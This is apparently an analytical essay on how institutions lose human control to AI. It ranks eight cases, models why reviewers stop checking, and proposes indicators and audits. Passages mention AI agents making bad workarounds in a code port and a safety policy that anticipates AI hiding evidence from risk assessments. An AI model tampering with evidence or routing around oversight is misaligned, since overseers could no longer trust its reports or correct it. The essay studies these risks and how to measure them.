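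Most of the losses in the table are losses of control over single decisions. By the standard of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they are not permanent disempowerment as long as people can still revise the arrangements.

Losing control of individual decisions can still weaken people's control over the rules. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop in which people sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. Officials who handle cases do much of the sensing, because they notice when a rule produces absurd results. Once those officials are gone, the people who write the rules see mostly totals, and budget totals don't distinguish false debts from real savings. The rule-makers then have less reason to think a rule needs changing, even though they can still change it.

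### What seems to decide the order

Speed explains which institutions lose human control over individual decisions, but not which ones lose control over the rules. Trading is the fastest of the eight cases, yet regulators changed its rules within weeks of the flash crash. Robodebt was much slower, with letters sent by post, but recipients needed three years to stop them.

Competition makes a loss of human control harder to reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares an economy that runs on AI to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. The comparison fits trading firms and AI companies, which would lose business if they went back to manual work alone. Welfare departments and courts have no competitors, but they can still give up control. Australia's welfare department gave up human review after the promise of savings persuaded the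 government, while Virginia's judges kept their discretion.

A legal requirement for a named human helps only if that person has the time and information to decide. Judges have to sign rulings, but that alone may not keep them in control, since Israeli officers reportedly had to approve targets too. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that Colorado gives people a right to human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which lets companies refuse in some cases. It also notes that organisations using an AI model cannot inspect it and have to rely on its provider's account. A reviewer may therefore be responsible for a decision without being able to examine how the model reached it.

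The best-supported factors are how visible the errors are and who bears the consequences. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 public disputes over AI and other algorithms. Four ended in the year they began, including the one over the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. In all four, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the institution had an alternative it could easily adopt. A lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, remains unresolved, partly because the alleged discrimination is spread across thousands of applicants and many employers.

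People's old skills affect whether they can regain control more than they affect when people start to lose it. Judges who had sentenced people for years without risk scores could ignore the scores, but a judge who had only ever edited AI drafts would find it harder to work without AI.

### A tentative ranking

The following order is a guess at how soon people, including those in charge, could lose the power to change an institution's direction:

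1. AI development, because companies compete intensely, outsiders see little of the evidence, and a serious mistake would harm many people outside the company.
2. News feeds and summaries, because readers rarely notice what is missing, and the reporters who could tell them may lose their income.
3. Military targeting, because armies fear slower review than their enemies', and the people on a target list cannot complain.
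4. Rents and fuel prices, because customers have little influence, although owners can still change the software.
5. Welfare agencies, which give up single decisions easily but have no competitors and answer to ministers who can stop the software.
6. Trading, because crashes are visible and hurt wealthy firms, which gives regulators support for new rules.
7. Political advice, because voters can ignore it and have other sources.
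8. Courts, because judges have to give public reasons, other judges can overrule them, and they still have the old skills.

The state's need for workers and taxpayers would probably last longer than any of these, since machines would first have to take over most paid work. But losing it would do the most damage, because that need gives governments a reason to keep the other institutions working for people.

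The two ends of the list are more reliable than the middle. AI development and courts differ on nearly every factor, whereas welfare agencies and landlords would swap places if competition counted slightly less. Eight cases are also too few to separate the effects of six possible causes, especially when the cases come from different countries and decades. Courts could move up several places within a few years if a surge in lawsuits led judges to sign drafts without reading the record.

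### Why sensible people stop checking

Nobody has to be lazy or deceived for an institution to stop checking its software. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI, or give it to AI and check the result. Suppose the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65%. If the worker catches 80% of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks by hand, the share of correct work is:

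0.65 + 0.35 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.86

Checking therefore gives the best results, but the worker weighs their own effort against their own reward. Suppose another worker is so poor at spotting the AI's errors that checking is not worth the effort. They get 75% of tasks right by hand, and the AI gets 65% right. A correct result is worth $140 to them, so their 10-point advantage is worth $14 per task. They value the effort of doing a task by hand at $13, so they do the work themselves. If the AI then improves to 66%, their advantage is worth only $12.60, and they hand over every task. The share of correct work falls from 75% to 66% as a result.

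The model generally produces sudden switches like this, so managers might get little warning before staff change how they work. The main version assumes that the worker knows how reliable the AI is, that all tasks are equally hard, and that the institution judges only results. It covers one task at a time, so it leaves out any gradual loss of skill.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain how a whole group can end up relying on unchecked work. In this game, each player does better by acting selfishly, but all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

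For example, two analysts each write half of a briefing with AI. Checking a half takes its author three hours and saves each analyst two hours of trouble later.

| What the analyst does | The other analyst checks | The other analyst does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | Gains 1 hour | Loses 1 hour |
| Does not check | Gains 2 hours | Gains nothing |

Each analyst is an hour better off not checking, whatever the other does. But if neither checks, neither gains anything, though each would have gained an hour if both had checked.

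Hila then considers how such choices add up across a society, where people may choose alone, learn from those around them or follow institutional rules. In a simple formula, the value of delegating to AI is:

quality of the work ÷ effort + r × number of people who delegate

where r is the advantage of working the same way as everyone else. Suppose the effort is 2 and r is 0.1. If ten people delegate and the quality is 10, delegating is worth 5 + 1 = 6. If 100 people delegate and unchecked errors have cut the quality to 4, it is worth 2 + 10 = 12. Delegating has become twice as attractive, although the work is less than half as good. Careful workers then have to join in or fall behind, which Hila calls delegation lock-in.

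A minority who keep checking could stop the whole group from locking in. Institutions could also change the payoffs by requiring people to disclose AI use, auditing their work and penalising carelessness.

Hila assumes the order of the payoffs rather than measuring it. The dilemma arises only if most of the benefit of checking goes to other people. A trader who would lose their own money has a good reason to check, while a welfare department whose errors hurt the people it serves has much less reason to. This supports the view that it matters who bears the losses from mistakes.

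Making checks easier may not be enough. Both analysts in the example would check if it took one hour instead of three. But in a simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), easier checking alone did not solve the problem, because people still copied colleagues who seemed to rely on AI without checking. Letting people see who had checked their work did help. The simulation keeps the AI's quality and the social network fixed, and is meant to identify useful kinds of intervention, not to predict how much people will check.

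### How a loss can spread

Societies usually rely on one institution to correct another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this may fail, because institutions can influence each other in harmful ways just as easily as in helpful ones. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway governments and public attitudes. Companies that grow rich through automation could similarly fund campaigns against laws limiting it.

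Using one institution to protect people from AI's effects on another can also shift the burden to the institution that steps in. If AI takes over paid work, a government could tax the profits and give people an income. People would then depend on the government for income, while it would no longer depend on their taxes. If voters asked the government to protect them from harmful AI-made media, it would gain power over what they read.

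Kulveit and colleagues add that similar incentives affect every institution at once. AI companies resist rules that would reduce their profits, and states compete to develop AI, so the institutions that should restrain each other may weaken together.

People might not notice the change at work, because AI may not replace them directly at first. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete first with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient, they could win even if their work reflects human values less well. Important work would then drift away from what people want while people were still doing part of it.

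*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative account set around 2049, imagines that as people earn less, they fund fewer independent newspapers, universities and think tanks, which leaves fewer people to examine what the government does. It also suggests that officials may trust an AI system most in areas too complex for anyone to check, because its decisions look more objective than a person's.

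Robodebt might have lasted longer if newspapers had closed and the Federal Court had relied on the same software supplier as the welfare department. No one has measured such a chain of losses, though. Links between institutions can also help people, as the court's power over the department did.

### Resistance and reversal

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes a broader version of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026. He argues that scenarios of gradual loss of control include only self-reinforcing feedback, in which each loss leads to another, and leave out the conflict and resistance that would slow or reverse the process. A widely believed warning about AI could move people to prevent what it predicts, unlike fear of a bank failure, which can cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money.

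Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls its companies more tightly. A loss of control in one country would then not have to become global.

The critique is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance but expect economic pressure and AI-assisted policing to weaken it. The Luddites are also a poor precedent for successful resistance, since Jedlička notes that such revolts often had only short-lived effects. He accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order.

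People have taken back some control in several of the eight cases:

| Case | Who did it | How long it took | Would it still work if they relied on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Regulators and exchanges | Weeks for the first new rule, two years for price bands | Mostly. They would still see prices fall, but might not understand why. |
| Rents | Tenants, the Justice Department and the courts | About three years from the first lawsuits to the federal settlement | Only if someone independent could inspect the software and its data. |
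| Robodebt | Two recipients and the Federal Court | About three years from the online launch | Probably, because anyone could redo the calculation. |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents and public pressure | Nine years for one mother | Less well, if software handled each complaint separately and nobody saw the pattern. |
| The Bun port | The engineer in charge | Hours, for the agents' bad workarounds | Only while the engineer could still judge code. |

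These cases support Jedlička's claim that losses of control can be reversed. But the reversals mostly came after the harm, and several were incomplete. No comparable reversals have occurred in news feeds or political advice, perhaps because so few people can show what the software left out.

Pi and colleagues describe a dispute in Idaho, where people challenged an algorithm that set their care budgets and the state called its formula a trade secret. The challengers argued instead that they had been given no fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 a court ordered the state to replace the algorithm. In 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began, the state had still not fully introduced the replacement. Pi and colleagues chose disputes that had become public, so their sample cannot show how often people succeed.

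Organisations rarely seem to abandon an AI system altogether. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases (about 4%) in which an organisation had dropped an AI system or plan. In 77 of them, the system was already in use. The true share may be higher, because the database does not record every outcome. The count also excludes systems that organisations repaired. In a separate survey by Chappidi and Singh, 28 people who work on AI described 12 abandoned systems and another five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned.

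The reversals in the table depended on people who could judge for themselves what had gone wrong. Jedlička's resistance therefore depends on institutions that can still do this, but they face the same pressure to automate as the institutions they correct.

The problem is hardest at AI companies. *The Law of Stop* notes that Anthropic's own safety policy foresees AI doing much of the research behind its risk assessments, and perhaps being able to hide evidence. The policy therefore requires very strong evidence, but *The Law of Stop* argues that this is a poor defence against a system that can tamper with that evidence. Outside reviewers would need their own experts, direct access to the original records and the freedom to publish their findings, a freedom Anthropic limited in METR's case.

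## What to measure across a society

Few institutions outside AI companies measure how much control people keep over their software, so reviewers would often have no records to examine. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring this control across whole societies, with separate figures for the economy, culture and politics. They expect this to be difficult, partly because there is no outside standard for how well an economy or a state should serve people.

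### What anyone already collects

Among the economic measures Kulveit and colleagues propose, labour's share of income has the longest official record. They also want to measure AI's share of GDP (a country's total output) separately from labour and capital. National accounts have no such category, and creating one would be hard. Suppose an accounting firm earns $1 million, pays $600,000 in wages and $100,000 to an AI supplier, and keeps $300,000 as profit. AI's share could be anything from 10% to 40%, depending on how much of the profit statisticians credit to the AI.

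Two of their other proposals come closer to measuring control: the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. Nobody appears to publish either figure. Surveys of whether firms use AI don't separate those that use it to draft emails from those that let it choose suppliers.

Researchers have made more progress on culture. The studies of newspapers and web pages estimate how much text AI writes, but they count articles and pages, whereas Kulveit and colleagues wanted to measure this for content that many people read or watch. They also wanted to track how common and how deep people's relationships with AI become. Anthropic's chat records give some idea of this, but only for one company's users.

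The political measures are the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand the law. A law's words and cross-references are easy to count, but a more complex law can be fairer. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits was simple, and an exception for hardship would have made it longer but fairer. They also suggest measuring how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. V-Dem, a long-running project that rates countries' democracy using experts' judgements, comes closest to measuring this, but it was not designed to separate AI's effects from those of ordinary politics.

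### An index, a dashboard and an audit

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose tracking how AI changes the power that technology companies, governments, academics and civil society have over one another. To describe one group's power over another, they would record six things, which are the first group's resources, its means of using them, which of the other group's actions it can influence, how strongly, and the costs to each side. Four groups have 12 relationships when each direction is counted separately, so the index would need 72 entries. If the technology sector were divided into ten parts, an option they suggest, it would need 936.

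A panel of experts would choose the indicators and data for the index. They would answer repeated rounds of surveys and see a summary of each other's views, until their answers stopped changing. The index is therefore still a design without results.

The index would also measure something narrower than gradual disempowerment. Kim and colleagues define power as a relation among human actors, so the index could detect a technology company gaining power over a government. But it might not change if a company's directors lost control of their own software and no other person gained that control.

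They warn against reducing power to one number, and the same caution applies to any combined score for human control. Suppose the share of errors that a court system's reviewers catch rises by 20 percentage points, while the share of cases that staff can decide without software falls by 20 points. The average of the two figures would stay the same, even though the court now depends more on its software.

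A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, aims to gather indicators of AI's growing influence over the economy, culture and social life, along with related news. It could help show where to look. But influence can grow without people losing control, so a similar dashboard for lifts would have raised a false alarm when automatic lifts replaced operators.

RAND's planned agency audits come closer to measuring the loss of human authority. In June 2026 Boudreaux said that evaluators already check whether each new model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but have no way to assess how organisations' use of the model affects human decision-making. RAND was developing audits to assess this.

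Such an audit would have to test how people work with the model as well as the model itself, because it matters whether they decide before or after they see the AI's draft. The developer cannot know which order each customer will choose, so customers would need to run audits too.

### A warning about borrowed numbers

Without data, researchers can be tempted to take figures from elsewhere. Subramanyam Sahoo's simulation in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* estimates how quickly institutions would lose the ability to challenge and change what AI recommends. In words, its main equation is:

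next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if people leave their skills unused)

If an institution delegates everything and its staff stop practising, capacity falls by 17% a year. A starting capacity of 100 falls to 83 after one year and about 6 after 15. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years.

The two loss rates come from studies of other things, such as manufacturers that outsourced work, and some of the citations don't seem to fit. Sahoo cites a 1989 book for the skills that Britain's prison service lost through privatisation, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992. Sahoo cites a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* for the claim that complex skills fade by 10–20% a month without practice. Sahoo converts monthly losses of at least 5% into a yearly loss of 8–12%, but a 5% monthly loss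 compounds to about 46% over a year.

Sahoo checks the model against American federal budgets and reports that spending on prevention fell to $92 billion in 2024, about 52% of all federal spending. But the government spent more than $6 trillion that year, so $92 billion would be less than 2%.

With other loss rates, the point of no return comes after 8 to 50 years. Sahoo treats the fact that it always comes as a sign that the result is robust. But capacity in the equation can only fall or stay level, even if an office hires and trains ten new officers, so any continuing loss must eventually cross any threshold.

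The simulation is therefore no guide to how much time institutions have. Sahoo's list of things to measure is more useful, and includes how long experts stay in their jobs and how often people challenge AI recommendations. Sahoo also calls for at least 30 years of data from ten or more organisations, which could replace the simulation's borrowed rates.

### Nine indicators

The first six indicators below correspond to the six tests, and the last three describe society as a whole.

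| Indicator and definition | Existing data | Under ordinary automation | Under lost control | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catch rate:** share of planted errors that reviewers correct | Airports test screeners this way, but few offices do. | It stays high, or auditors catch what reviewers miss. | It falls each year and nobody acts. | The planted errors became harder to spot. |
| **Minutes per decision:** median time a reviewer spends on a case | Case software often records it, but agencies seldom publish it. | It falls for easy cases only. | It falls just as much for hard cases. | Better screens save time on every case. |
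| **Restored options:** how often people choose an option that software had rejected and a tester put back at random | Almost none | People rarely choose it. | People choose it more often than chance would predict. | People pick it because it is unfamiliar. |
| **Real appeals:** share of appeals heard by a person who can reverse the result | Tribunals and large online platforms count reversals. | It stays high, and repeated reversals change the rule. | It falls, or reversals never change the rule. | Software grants the strongest appeals at once, so fewer reach a person. |
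| **Drills:** share of normal work that staff complete correctly with the system off | Firms rehearse outages, but seldom test staff's judgement. | Staff are slower but accurate. | Staff cannot tell what the right decision is. | Demand has grown beyond what people could ever handle. |
| **Response delay:** time from a vote, law or ruling to a change in results | Researchers can reconstruct it for single cases. | It stays short. | It lengthens, or the rule changes and results do not. | Opponents delay the change in court. |
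| **Unsupervised spending:** money AI commits without a person approving the payment | No public series | It grows within limits that people revise. | It grows and nobody revises the limits. | Companies relabel old automatic payments as AI. |
| **AI share of reading:** share of people's reading time spent on AI text | Estimates cover pages and articles, not reading time. | It grows, with disclosure. | It grows mostly undisclosed while original reporting shrinks. | Most of the growth is in weather reports. |
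| **Labour's share:** share of income that goes to workers | Official US figures appear every quarter. | It may fall, but strikes and votes still change policy. | It falls, and governments respond less to workers. | Unions weakened for other reasons. |

Nearly all of these measures could change for an innocent reason, so they are more useful together. If reviewers spend less time on each case but still catch most planted errors, they have probably become more efficient. If review time and the share of errors caught both fall, and staff also fail drills, the office is losing the ability to check its software. An institution that can track only two of these measures should probably choose drills and response delay, which correspond to the Return and Response tests.

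### How to show that AI caused the change

An office's catch rate could fall after it buys AI because the office was already overworked. To separate the two explanations, researchers could use staggered adoption, in which some offices get the software earlier than others. Suppose catch rates fall from 60% to 45% in the offices that get it first, and from 60% to 55% in those still waiting. The estimated effect of the software is:

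(45 − 60) − (55 − 60) = −10 percentage points

This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more plausible if the department chooses the order at random.

Gradual losses can be easy to miss with this method. Suppose every office loses 5 points a year from the moment it adopts the software. An office in its first year and one in its second both lose 5 points, so a researcher who compared them would find no effect. Researchers have to compare adopters with offices that have not adopted yet. Even those offices may have stopped training staff because they expect the software, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

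When all of an agency's offices adopt the software at once, researchers could compare the agency with a similar one that has not adopted it. The best matches would have similar caseloads and staffing, and appeal results that had moved together for several years before the adoption. But matching cannot account for traits that nobody recorded. For example, a director determined to cut costs might both buy the software and discourage appeals.

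Randomly assigning cases gives a clearer answer to a narrower question. An agency could divide 3,000 cases by lot into three equal groups. Software alone would decide the first group. Reviewers would decide the second after seeing the software's recommendation, and in the third they would record a decision before seeing it. Experts would check every case before the agency sent out a result. If they found 50 errors in the first group, 42 in the second and 20 in the third, showing reviewers the recommendation first would have led to 22 more errors.

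That trial would measure how review works now, not how people's skills change over time. To study skills, a department could randomly assign half its offices to work without the software one day a week, then give every office the same drill after two years.

Researchers can't randomly assign AI to whole countries. To learn whether states respond less to citizens whose work they no longer need, they would have to compare countries that differ in many other ways. The dispute over oil's effect on democracy shows how hard this is.

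### What would count against the hypothesis

If the hypothesis is right, institutions that need people less will serve them less well. The best evidence against it would come from places where AI has already taken over most of the work. Suppose welfare agencies in ten countries let software make most decisions. The prediction would be wrong for welfare agencies if, ten years later, their staff still passed drills and changes in the law still reached claimants as quickly as in agencies that had kept their officers. It would be wrong more broadly if labour's share of income fell sharply and governments stayed just as responsive, especially in the countries where that share fell furthest.

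If responsiveness fell equally in agencies with and without AI, the cause would more likely be budgets or politics.

Good results from institutions that have automated little would prove much less than good results from heavily automated ones. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can grow for years before they collapse, so a supporter of the hypothesis could dismiss any reassuring figure by saying that the loss of human authority will come later. To prevent this, researchers should state in advance how much automation would be a fair test, how long they will wait and how large a decline they expect.

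### What European law will make measurable

The EU's AI Act could supply some of the missing data. It sets special duties for high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the examples of software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit. These systems must automatically log events while they run, and organisations generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. The people who oversee the systems must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

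These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amending law published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will apply to uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Mills notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that the delay did not change the duty of human oversight itself.

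Companies that follow the EU's official technical standards will be presumed to comply with the AI Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had finished only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The unfinished standards could still require logs that help measure human control.

Without such a requirement, the logs may contain little about reviewers. The Act specifically requires logs to identify who checked a result only for certain systems that recognise people from a distance, for example by their faces. For most other uses, it does not clearly require logs to show how long a reviewer spent or whether they changed the outcome. Even a complete log would not give a catch rate, because it would not show which decisions were wrong. An agency that deleted its logs after six months could not detect a ten-year decline unless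 it had saved a summary.

The Act's coverage is also uneven. It classifies decisions about public benefits and some court work as high-risk, but not rent-setting or news ranking, and it excludes military systems. AI developers have separate duties for general-purpose models. The high-risk duties would therefore produce little data on the four institutions that seem likely to lose human control first.

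### What the Manchester Compact would have to measure

In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international AI agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will reach during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the compact. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami, so governments have not yet settled what the compact would measure. The institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

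The first guardrail is that AI does what "we" want, and that "we" can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Planted errors could test whether people notice faults, and drills could measure how long they take to stop a system and carry on without it. The compact would also have to define "we". Rent-setting software that did exactly what landlords wanted would meet this guardrail if "we" meant landlords, but not if it meant their tenants.

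Under the second guardrail, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Governments could measure the time between a developer discovering a problem and reporting it. A count of incidents would be harder to interpret, because a rise could mean more failures or more honest reporting. It could also miss gradual losses. Robodebt's software worked as its designers intended, so no single false debt would have looked like a malfunction.

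The third guardrail would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. The compact could record what share of the requested evidence these experts receive and how much of it they may publish. Anthropic's redactions in METR's case suggest why it matters how much they may publish.

The fourth is that the public can be confident AI is a force for good. A poll could measure confidence, but people might be confident because services were cheap and pleasant, even as they lost the power to change them. Burnham also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Response delay would measure that better than a poll, because it shows whether a vote or a new law still changes what the software does.

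Moon and Boudreaux suggest requiring a minimum human presence in the groups that can settle a decision, a rule the compact could adopt for democratic governance, military force and critical infrastructure. Countries could verify this more easily than most of the other measures, at least on paper. But an army could satisfy the rule with officers who approve each target in 20 seconds, so it would also need to require a minimum catch rate.
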